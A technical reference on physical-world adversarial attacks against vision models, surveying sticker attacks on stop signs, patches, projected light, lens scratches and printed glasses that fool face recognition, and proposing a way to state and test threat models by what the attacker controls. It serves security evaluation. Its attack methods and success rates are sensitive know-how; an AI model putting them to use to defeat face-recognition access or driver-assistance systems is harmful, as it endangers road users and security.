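# Physical-world adversarial attacks on vision systems: stating, testing and defending by what the attacker controls

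## How a physical attack reaches a vision model

A physical-world adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, the light on it or a camera that causes a computer vision model to give a wrong answer. A sticker on a road sign, a pattern on a shirt or a beam from a projector can cause such an error. The models are neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of labelled images. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and face recognition use them today. The research began with stored images. In 2014 Szegedy and others showed that edits too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer. A few years later Kurakin and others printed such images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that the photographs could still cause errors.

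In the best-known case, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that resembled graffiti. A sign-recognition network they had trained classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, the wrong label they had chosen in advance, in every image of their lab test and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. These results are for single images. Whether a car would have run the stop sign depends on much that happens before and after the network.

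### From the sign to the brakes

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, sort attacks by whether the attacker acts on the object, on the camera, or in the space between them. A car's vision pipeline has more stages than these three, and an attacker can't reach most of them.

| Stage | What can vary | Who might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of the sign | Colour, wear, dirt, stickers | The road authority, or anyone who can reach the sign |
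| Light | Sun, cloud, shadow, headlamps | Usually nobody; an attacker who projects light or casts a shadow |
| Viewing geometry | Distance, angle, obstructions | The driver; an attacker who decides where camera and object go |
| Lens and sensor | Dirt, scratches, focus, exposure, sensor noise | The owner, or anyone who can touch the camera |
| Image processing | Noise removal, sharpening, brightness curve, resizing | The manufacturer |
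| Model | Type of network, training data, confidence threshold | The developer |
| Tracker | Number of frames that confirm or delete an object | The developer |
| Vehicle | Speed, braking distance | The developer and the driver |

The surface already differs from what the attacker designed, because printers cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt and colleagues built this into their search for a pattern with a penalty from earlier work on face recognition, the non-printability score:

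$$NPS = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

For each colour $\hat{p}$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the colours $P$ that the printer can produce, then adds up the results. A printable colour is at distance zero from itself, so it adds nothing to the sum, while a colour far from anything printable adds a lot. Light alters the colours again after printing. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on attacking models that steer robots, reports that a patch designed purely on a computer generally stops working once printed, and attributes this to the combined effects of the printer, the camera and the ambient light.

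Geometry sets how large the sign appears. In the simplest camera model, the pinhole, a sign of real size $L$ at distance $D$ makes an image of size $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. Half the distance, twice the size. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used this to work out how often a car at constant speed $v$, recording $\eta$ frames a second, captures the sign at each size:

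$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

Here $F$ is the number of frames, and the $s^2$ in the denominator means that small views are the most common. At 25 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves about 56 cm between frames. Its camera records about 54 frames between 45 and 15 metres from the sign but only about 20 between 15 and 4 metres, even though the sign grows nearly fourfold in that second stretch. A sticker therefore has to work on a sign that is tiny in most frames and large in a few. The viewing angle also changes as the car passes the sign beside the lane.

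An attacker who can touch the camera can alter the image at the lens, but only with limited control. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that scratches the lens or its protective cover. The attacker chooses a few properties of the scratch, but the optics and whatever light source is in the scene determine the streak in the picture. The attacker has no access to the exposure or later brightness adjustments.

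An image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, turns the sensor's noisy raw output into an ordinary colour picture. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes this as a complex and highly non-linear sequence of operations. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that the ISP can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it, or introduce one, contrary to the long-held assumption that patterns pass through more or less intact. They put the same classifier behind different cameras and designed patterns that caused errors behind one camera but not the others. Their attacks succeeded 92% of the time when they altered the raw sensor data to target one ISP, and about 90% of the time when they altered the scene in front of a particular lens. A sticker cannot edit raw data, so the second figure is the better guide to a physical attack. A result from one camera is therefore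 weak evidence about another camera that runs the same network. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work on patches, in which differences between cameras strongly affected whether an attack still worked.

The model comes next, and each of its outputs covers only one frame. A tracker links these outputs over time. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and drops the track after enough consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried settings that needed 5, 6 or 40 consecutive misses, which take between a quarter of a second and two seconds at 20 frames a second. A planner then decides whether to stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

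In their first test, Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated such a chain with five combinations of published attack and detector, using detection rates measured from real printed signs. The most effective attack averaged a 71.2% success rate against the detector alone, but that average includes distances beyond 20 metres, where this detector also missed the clean sign. The simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Close to the sign, the detector found it often enough for the tracker to keep tracking it before the car reached its braking distance. They later varied the tracker and the braking at 35 mph. With gentle braking, one of the same attacks made the car run the stop sign in 20% of simulations when the tracker dropped an object after 6 misses, and in 50% when it dropped one after 5. With harder braking, the attack caused no violations.

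Some production cars retain a detected sign for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to four commercial car models for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment when the car could register it.

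### Stored pixels and physical changes

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image after capture, so the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. A physical attack acts earlier. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) puts the boundary at the camera's imaging and counts interference with the lens as physical. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker controls the surroundings and external objects but has no access to the system's own sensors. Only the first definition counts scratching the lens as a physical attack, so two papers can both use the word "physical" and mean different attackers. The wider definition fits the optics better, since a person who scratches a lens still cannot choose the value of any pixel.

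Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the difference between the two kinds of attack in one line. In a digital attack the model receives $x + \delta$, the clean image plus the computed change. In a physical attack it receives

$$x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for manufacture, $\mathcal{R}$ for the camera's re-sampling of the result, and $c$ for the conditions at that moment.

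A small $\delta$ rarely reaches the model intact. If an edit moves each pixel up or down by 8 of 255 brightness levels, the printer's colour error and the sensor's noise may each be as large. Distance weakens the edit more. If the pattern is 300 dots wide in the file and 60 pixels wide in the camera's picture, each pixel averages 25 dots. Where neighbouring dots moved up and down independently, the average moves by about a fifth as much, 1.6 levels, and the ISP's noise removal is designed to remove such fluctuations. Networks also resize their input, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that resizing always weakens the adversarial signal. Many digital methods also alter the background of an image, but an attacker can't repaint the street behind a stop sign for every angle of approach.

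Attackers therefore mostly stopped trying to make their changes invisible. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern of limited size, optimised to cause an error whenever it is in view. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes an early example, a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that hides the person holding it from a person detector.

### Lighting, viewpoint, placement and noise

Four conditions cover most of what $c$ and the printing process can do to a pattern.

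- **Lighting** is the brightness, colour and direction of the light on the scene, including shadows and glare.
- **Viewpoint** is the distance and angle from which the camera records the object.
- **Placement** is where the adversarial object sits relative to its target, at what size and which way up.
- **Noise** is the unwanted difference between the intended pattern and the recorded one: printing error, blur and sensor noise.

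Any of them can be attacker-controlled, meaning the attacker can set or choose it, or environmental, meaning it varies without the attacker's choice. For a sticker on a road sign, the attacker chooses the placement, but the viewpoint depends on passing traffic. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on testing patches in reconstructed scenes, points out that a patch stays fixed after deployment, but its effect keeps changing with the camera's path and the target's pose.

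Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of their stickers affected the result, so they first computed a sparse pattern over the whole sign to find its weak regions and then put the stickers there. The survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues describes an attack on face recognition that used ordinary cartoon stickers and searched only for the position and rotation at which they caused an error.

### Classifiers, detectors and the attacker's goal

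A classifier returns one label for a whole image, while a detector returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and label objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then label them, which tends to make them slower but more accurate.

The sign network that Eykholt and colleagues attacked was a classifier working on a cropped image of the sign, which is an easier target than a detector. The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attack on a detector has to defeat the classification in many boxes at different scales. Around the time of the sticker experiment, Lu and others tried printed adversarial signs on detectors and concluded that the detectors of the day withstood them. Later attacks did succeed against detectors,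 but a result on a classifier still can't be assumed to hold for a detector.

Attackers also want different errors. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack aims at one particular label $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$, which is usually harder. A disappearance attack (also "hiding attack") makes a detector return no box for an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it return a box for an object that is not. In face recognition, an attack is usually called dodging when the system fails to recognise the attacker, and impersonation when it takes the attacker for a chosen other person.

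### Knowledge of the model and control of the scene

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, but according to NIST, studying this case tests a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally. They can send it inputs and observe the outputs, or design the pattern on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. However, Guesmi and colleagues use "grey-box" for transfer from one network to another, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call black-box.

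None of these words describes what the attacker can do in front of the camera. A threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge and means of acting, needs a separate entry for that. NIST also lists capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions. In the stop-sign experiment, Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifier but did not control the viewing distances and angles in the road test, so the stickers had to work at whichever ones the drive produced.

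An attacker can control how a patch is presented without knowing the model's internals. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova and Shumitskaya, 2026) demonstrates this in a black-box setting with an adversarial patch on a phone screen, which stopped a working face-recognition camera from recognising authorised users. The person holding the phone can choose where to hold it and how close to stand. Participants could also adjust the pattern and see the effect immediately, which is impossible with a sticker already on a sign.

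## Writing down who controls each condition

Published taxonomies sort attacks in several useful ways, but most don't record what the attacker can do about each condition in front of the camera.

### What the published taxonomies record

In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) count capabilities as part of a threat model but classify attacks only by goal, knowledge and "strategy". Strategy covers the type of perturbation (added noise, or a geometric change such as a rotation) and the algorithm that finds it. Leaving out capabilities matters little for digital attacks, where every attacker can edit the pixels, but physical attackers differ mostly in their capabilities.

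The survey of attacks and defences by Wei and colleagues sorts physical attacks by task (such as face recognition or self-driving), physical form (patch, optical attack or 3D-printed object) and the attacker's knowledge. Someone who looks up an attack on traffic-sign recognition can learn that it used light and needed no access to the model's internals, but not whether the attacker knew where the car would be. The survey treats distance, angle and illumination as disturbances that an attack must withstand. That is accurate for a sticker on a road sign, but someone who holds a patch up to a camera chooses the distance.

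The physical form of an attack is also a poor guide to what the attacker controls. Wei and colleagues list an attack that casts a shadow on a sign as a patch, although the attacker changes only the light. They class some attacks that target a sensor with sound or pulses of light as grey-box, which presents access to a device as a degree of knowledge.

Another way to sort attacks is by point of entry. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this for robots that run on large AI models, defining the entry point as the first point at which the attacker makes the system's information untrustworthy. It is the scene if someone puts up a written command that the robot reads correctly and obeys, and the sensor input if someone distorts the light or the pixels. This tells a defender where to look. But they treat viewing angle, distance and lighting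 as constraints on a physical attack, and an attacker may be able to choose all three.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect on the vehicle, with attacks that made it crash, leave its lane or ignore a signal. It describes 21 papers under 12 categories. The "attack scenario" category lists the conditions an attack needs, such as a car at an intersection, but not who brings them about. The attacker may have waited there for one particular car, or the attack may work on any passing car. The taxonomy also puts people who print a patch on the road, project images of pedestrians or use flying patches against drones into a single group, attackers who can only manipulate the environment. The patch on the road stays as it is, but the projected image can change from one second to the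 next and the flying patch can move.

The fullest account of what an attacker may do comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their complaint was that papers on defences nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly, and that hardly any of these papers named a real system with such an attacker. They ask what error the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, who moves first, and what inputs the attacker is free to produce. For the inputs they distinguish five "action spaces":

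- With an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no person could detect.
- With a *content-preserving perturbation*, any change will do if the content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film it, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks genuine to a person. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that leaves the guards looking at an ordinary face.
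- A *content-constrained input* can be anything that carries the necessary content, as spam has to deliver its advertisement.
- An *unconstrained input* can be anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has nobody else to convince.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which an attacker's change had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. This is a strong argument for describing physical attackers by what they can do, since a sticker that passers-by notice and ignore serves the attacker as well as an invisible one.

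However, the five action spaces do not specify who controls the scene. If there were no guards, Gilmer and colleagues would call the banned visitor's attack unconstrained, like the thief's. But the thief can take the phone home and choose the light, angle and distance, while the visitor has to walk past cameras that somebody else installed. Gilmer and colleagues call the constraints that come from acting in the physical world "somewhat orthogonal" to their taxonomy, and leave them to each application.

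The closest precedent for recording control is *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, by Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They wanted to fit these attacks into ordinary cybersecurity risk assessment, where risk is the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. Using printed patches on traffic signs as their example, they count "controllable context factors" among an attacker's capabilities and consider separately the factors that the environment imposes. This split is a good start but too coarse, because a condition outside the attacker's control may be one they know exactly, one they can respond to, or one they have to accept.

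### Four entries for each condition

The record needs one line for each condition, with one of four entries:

- *Sets*: the attacker chooses the value, as the thief chooses the light.
- *Knows*: the attacker cannot change the value but learns it before making the pattern. A security camera on a wall stays at the same height and angle, and anyone can go and look at it.
- *Reacts*: the attacker learns the value only during the attack, but can still change the pattern. Someone with a projector can see that the sun has come out.
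- *Accepts*: the attacker can neither change the value nor respond to it. At best they know how often each value occurs.

A list of who controls each condition usually needs more than four entries to cover lighting, viewpoint, placement and noise. An attacker with a projector sets the projected light but has to react to daylight, so lighting needs two entries. Printing error and sensor noise also need separate entries, because the attacker can measure printing error by printing a test sheet but has to accept sensor noise.

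Each line also needs a range. "Accepts the viewing distance" could mean 5 to 10 metres or 5 to 100, and a pattern that works over the shorter range may fail over the longer one. An attacker who picks the site narrows the range in their favour. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can use any stop sign from one who needs a particular intersection. The first can partly control the conditions by looking for a shaded road with slow traffic, while the second has to accept the conditions at that intersection.

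The entries depend on timing. Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first because a defender who moves second has a large advantage. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of its output and train on them. Order matters for the scene too, because a sticker user has to choose the pattern before the weather sets in, while a projector user can choose it afterward. Under both *knows* and *reacts*, the attacker picks the pattern after learning the condition. But advance knowledge helps a sticker user only if the condition stays the same for as long as the sticker has to work. An attacker who knows that it will be sunny at noon and dark at eight still has to use the same pattern at both times.

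### Five classes of attacker

This reference sorts published threat models into five groups by what the attacker can set. The grouping is not a standard.

| Class | What the attacker sets | What they usually accept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages the capture | Viewpoint, placement, often the light | The camera and its image processing | A patch on a phone screen, held up to a face-recognition camera |
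| Controls a surface | The pattern on the target and its position | Viewpoint and light | Stickers on a stop sign; a printed shirt |
| Adds an object | The object's look and position | The target's own surface, viewpoint and light | A billboard beside the road |
| Controls the light | The added light and its timing | Daylight, and often the viewpoint | A pattern that a projector throws onto a sign |
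| Reaches the camera | What covers or disturbs the lens or sensor | The scene in front of the camera | A translucent sticker on the lens |

An attacker who stages the capture may need little skill. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted on Twitter after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who posted them presumably had no training in machine learning and no access to the model, but they could choose the object, compose the picture and keep only the attempts that worked.

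The surface class and the object class differ in whether the attacker can touch the target. In one of the papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise, a pattern on a billboard to the left of the road changed a model's predicted steering angle, and the simulated car left the road or crashed. The attacker changed neither the road nor the car, so this attacker belongs in the object class. Someone who paints false lane markings belongs in the surface class, because the paint alters the surface that the model has to interpret.

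Attackers who use light can change their pattern quickly, but their success depends on the ambient light. Wei and colleagues note that, in face recognition, light is easier to adapt than a printed patch, which is hard to update. They also describe an attack that projects patterns onto faces, whose developers reported that it can fail because of strong ambient light or unfavourable head poses.

An attacker who reaches the camera affects every image it captures. One attack in the same survey used a translucent sticker on the lens to make a Tesla's driver-assistance system mistake red traffic lights for green ones. The attacker did not need to go near any traffic light, but could not choose which ones the car would encounter.

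Some attacks don't fit neatly into one class. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a patch on the back of a truck, disguised as an advertisement, that stops the car behind from detecting the truck or makes the truck seem farther away. The attacker controls a surface, but the truck's driver also influences the distance between the two vehicles. Because the class is only a shorthand, testers should use the line-by-line record to choose which tests to run in such cases.

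The classes do not form a single scale from weak to strong, because attackers in different classes control different things. An attacker with a projector can switch the pattern on for one car and off for the next, which one with a sticker cannot do. But the sticker still works in bright sunlight and after the attacker has left.

The same problem arises when ranking attackers by what they know. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, place one attacker above another only if the higher one's information includes or yields everything the lower one has. Someone with a model's parameters ranks above someone who can only query it for labels, because the parameters are enough to compute the labels. But someone with the training data and someone with an unrelated set of images can't be ranked against each other, because neither set includes or yields the other. The ranking is therefore a partial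 order. Control over the scene can be ranked the same way, with one attacker stronger than another only if the first can do everything the second can.

### How much control is worth

Within one class, where the attacker has the same patterns to choose from, more control never lowers the best achievable success rate. Let $s(a,e)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds in condition $e$. Then

$$\max_a \min_e s(a,e) \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_e\, s(a,e) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_e \max_a s(a,e) \;\le\; \max_a \max_e s(a,e)$$

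where $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over the conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. The order of the symbols from left to right is the order of the moves. In $\max_a \mathbb{E}_e$ the attacker picks a pattern and then the conditions vary. In $\mathbb{E}_e \max_a$ the conditions come first and the attacker picks a pattern to suit them.

Each value belongs to a different attacker:

- The *everywhere value*, $\max_a \min_e s$, is for an attacker who needs one pattern that works in every condition, and who therefore judges each pattern by its worst result.
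- The *fixed value*, $\max_a \mathbb{E}_e s$, is for an attacker who puts up one pattern and accepts whatever conditions come. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises one pattern for its average effect over many sampled views, aims at this value.
- The *responsive value*, $\mathbb{E}_e \max_a s$, is for an attacker who sees the condition and then picks the best pattern for it.
- The *staged value*, $\max_a \max_e s$, is for an attacker who chooses both the pattern and the condition.

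The everywhere value is at most the fixed value because a pattern's worst result cannot exceed its average. The fixed value is at most the responsive value because a fixed pattern does no better in any condition than the best pattern for that condition, and so does no better on average. The responsive value is at most the staged value because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

Suppose an attacker has two patches, and the camera is equally likely to be close to them, at a middle distance or far away. The numbers in this example are invented.

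| | Close | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Patch B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Better patch in each view | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

An attacker who needs a patch that works everywhere picks B, because A never works from far away. The everywhere value is B's worst result, 0.40. An attacker who has to leave one patch in place also picks B, for its average of 0.50. An attacker who can swap patches uses A close up and B otherwise, for an average of (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63. An attacker who chooses the view uses A close up and succeeds with probability 0.90.

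The same two patches therefore yield 0.40, 0.50, 0.63 or 0.90. A is the better patch only when the attacker can bring the camera close. A test that uses only the patch from a staged demonstration would underestimate the fixed attacker's average at 0.40, because a real attacker in that position would have made B.

Partial control gives values in between. If the attacker can tell only whether the camera is far away, they use A for the close and middle views and B for the far one. The average is then (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.53, a small gain over leaving B in place.

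Unlike the everywhere and staged values, the fixed and responsive values also depend on how often each view occurs. If 80% of the views were close, 10% middle and 10% far, patch A would average 0.75 and patch B 0.50. The fixed attacker would switch to A, and the fixed value would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 although neither patch had changed. Anyone who reports an average therefore has to give the proportion of each condition in it.

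The ordering does not hold between classes, because the available patterns differ. Suppose an attacker projects A and B instead of printing them, and daylight halves their success rates. This attacker can switch patterns at will but still averages only 0.32, below the 0.50 of an attacker with a printed copy of B, because the projected patterns are too weak.

Where the ordering does hold, it can expose a faulty test. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a reported result in which a defence does better against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, they take this as evidence of an incomplete evaluation, for example one where the search for an attack got stuck on a mediocre solution. The physical equivalent would be a responsive attacker scoring lower than a fixed one with the same patterns,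 views and knowledge. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the tester should look for a fault in the search before crediting the system with any robustness.

### A complete statement for a stop sign

The stop sign is a favourite example in the field, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it describes a sensible attacker. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. All four values defined above are then 1, so control over the conditions makes no difference. They add that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over.

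Anyone who proposes a threat model with stickers therefore has to explain why the attacker would use them. The attacker may want a stop sign to keep looking usable, so that human drivers still stop and nobody reports it for repair. Serban and colleagues note that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not exist in the real world. Stating the threat model completely lets readers judge for themselves how realistic the attacker is, although it can't ensure that such an attacker exists.

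The following statement is complete enough to test against. Its details are illustrative.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | The car fails to stop at the sign. Any model output that leads to this counts. |
| System | One named car model and software version, including its camera, tracker and brakes |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and owns no car of this model to test on. |
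| Class | Controls a surface |
| Action space | Stickers on up to a fifth of the sign's face. A human driver must still read it as a stop sign, and no one reports it within a week. Removing, turning or covering the sign is outside the threat model. |
| Site | One given intersection, which the attacker does not choose |
| Placement | Sets, once |
| Distance and angle | Accepts. The car approaches in the normal lane, from 60 metres away to the stop line, at 25 to 35 mph. |
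| Light | Accepts. The week includes sun, cloud and night with headlamps. |
| Printing error | Knows, from test prints |
| Sensor noise and exposure | Accepts |
| Order of moves | The developer releases the software, then the attacker puts up the stickers. Neither changes anything during the week. |
| Trial | One approach by one car |
| Measure | The share of approaches in which the car fails to stop, minus the same share with a clean sign in the same conditions |
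| Value claimed | Fixed: one sticker design, averaged over the week's mix of traffic and light |

The choice of trial affects what counts as a condition. If each camera frame is a trial, distance is a condition that varies between trials. Here the trial is a whole approach, so every car passes through all the distances, and the conditions that vary between trials are speed, light and the car's exact path. A success rate per frame cannot be entered as the success rate per approach, even if the attacker and the stickers are the same.

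Several lines would change for a different attacker. An attacker who could choose the intersection in the "site" line would also have some influence over speed and light. One who could return each evening to replace the stickers could react to the weather from day to day but not to the individual car, so the claimed value would lie between "fixed" and "responsive".

By contrast, a vaguer statement such as "An attacker with access to a stop sign can use stickers to fool a car's vision system in real-world conditions" fits four different success rates, all of them correct. If patches A and B are two sticker designs and each frame is a trial, a researcher who photographs design A from close up can report 90%. Another can test both designs at each distance, take the better result each time and report the average, 63%, although nobody can swap stickers while a car is approaching. A third can leave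 design B on the sign for the whole drive and report 50%. The manufacturer, who wants a lower number, can report that the better design overall succeeds only 40% of the time from far away.

A single paper can also switch between these values. Its abstract may report the 90% from the close-up photographs, while its discussion concerns cars in traffic, where the fixed value of 50% is relevant. The complete statement prevents this because it specifies that the attacker must commit to one design in advance and accept every view.

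Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that not all of the papers they examined made the threat model explicit, and that they often had to infer it from the description of the algorithm. At least two reviewers read each paper. Of the 228 cells they filled in on a shared spreadsheet, they had major disagreements over about 20 and minor ones over about 80. The attacker's knowledge caused the most disagreement at first, even though it is the part of a threat model for which the field has standard terms. The field has no standard terms for control over light and viewpoint, and readers usually have to work out from the description of the experiment which of the four values a percentage represents.

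## Testing against an attacker who stages the capture

Staged capture is realistic wherever people present something to a fixed camera. Someone at a door with face recognition chooses when to step up, how to hold their head and what to wear, and can often try again. A shopper at a self-service till decides which side of a product the camera sees. The survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues mentions an attack on such tills using patches that looked like trademarks. A customer who photographs an identity document for a bank's app also holds the camera. The operator still decides how the software processes the image, how close a match has to be and how many attempts to allow.

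### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran an early test of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. They had full access to Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into everyday categories. They altered stored images by at most a set number of brightness levels per pixel and did nothing to help the alterations survive printing. They then printed the clean and altered versions, photographed the sheets with a phone and used the network to classify the photographs.

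They deliberately did not control the exact light, distance or angle, but they took every photograph in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. Software then used markers in the corners of each sheet to cut out the pictures, straighten them and scale them to their original size, which removed much of the remaining variation in viewpoint. They discarded any photograph in which the software missed a marker, which never removed more than 10% of the images.

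The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 of 255 levels. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen images. The attack gain is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on altered images, in percentage points.

| Method | Stored images: clean, altered | Photographs: clean, altered | Gain, stored | Gain, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
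| Fast (one step) | 85.3%, 36.3% | 79.8%, 36.4% | 49.0 | 43.4 |
| Basic iterative | 81.4%, 28.4% | 72.9%, 49.0% | 53.0 | 23.9 |
| Iterative, aiming at the least likely label | 79.4%, 1.0% | 71.1%, 60.0% | 78.4 | 11.1 |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attack methods. The one that was almost perfect on stored images was the weakest on photographs, so a tester who chose an attack by its score on stored images would have chosen the wrong one.

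Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss with a *destruction rate*:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})\;C(T(X^k_{adv}))}{\sum_k C(X^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})}$$

$C$ is 1 if the network classifies an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $\overline{C}$ is the reverse, and $T$ is the process of printing, photographing and cropping. The denominator counts the images on which the digital attack worked, and the numerator counts those the network classified correctly again after capture.

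Suppose a tester starts with ten images and the network recognises eight of them. It misclassifies the altered versions of six of those eight. After the six altered images are printed and photographed, the network classifies two of them correctly, so $d = 2/6$, or 33%. In the experiment, the rate was 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for the method that targets the least likely label.

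A weak attack can have a low destruction rate. If an attack fools the network on only one image out of a hundred, and still does so after capture, its destruction rate is 0%, the best possible. The formula also counts errors caused by the camera as successes for the attack. In the first row of the table, photographing the clean images lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A tester should therefore report the attack gain after capture alongside the destruction rate.

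### Why the subtler changes were lost

The fast method moves every pixel by the full allowance in one step. The iterative methods move pixels one level at a time and recompute the best direction after each step. This produces a finer pattern that fits the exact pixel values of one stored image and does not always use the full allowance. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that capture destroys such patterns more easily because it changes those values.

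Their simulations support this. Moderate changes in brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of those aiming at the least likely label. Blur, noise and image compression, which obscure fine detail, destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" also tested a more selective attacker, who prints only images that the network already gets wrong with at least 80% confidence. This selection helped the fast method, leaving the network correct on only 5.1% of the photographs of altered images. But the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the network once photographed, rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the iterative least-likely class method. High confidence on the stored image was a sign that the pattern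 fitted that image too closely. An attacker who stages the capture would choose among photographs instead of files, and a tester should do the same.

According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), prints like these seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera and the light, distance and angle change little. This seriously limits attacks on road signs but hardly affects a person standing at a door.

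### Printed glasses in a windowless room

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested attackers who staged the capture. Three of the researchers wore glasses with patterns printed on the frames and stood at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. They had full access to two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and all three were among the people each network could recognise. Each attack was tested on about 30 to 50 photographs, and each photograph counted as one trial.

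| Network | Attacker | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, with acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The standard frames never fooled the smaller network when attacker C wore them, so C needed larger ones. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because C was the only one of the three attackers who wore glasses in the training photographs.

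The last column is the most relevant to a door, because a real system accepts a face only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. For the smaller network, Sharif and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected every ordinary stranger and still accepted 92% of genuine photographs. Both of the 16% success rates fell to zero with this threshold, and repeating an attack doesn't help if it never reaches the threshold. Sharif and colleagues remark that success in one attempt out of six may be enough where a system doesn't limit attempts. Without the threshold, an attacker with a 16% chance per attempt would succeed within ten attempts 83% of the time if attempts were independent, since $1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.83$.

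This experiment kept the lighting constant, so it did not test the effect of changes in lighting. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by the same group, varied the lighting from about the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. In informal trials, the 2016 method performed poorly under these conditions. A newer method, which modelled the effect of light on the printed colours, had average success rates of 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation across three attackers and four networks. For one attacker, removing the lighting model cut dodging success from 88% to 40%, although with only four networks to compare, the difference was marginally significant ($p = 0.06$).

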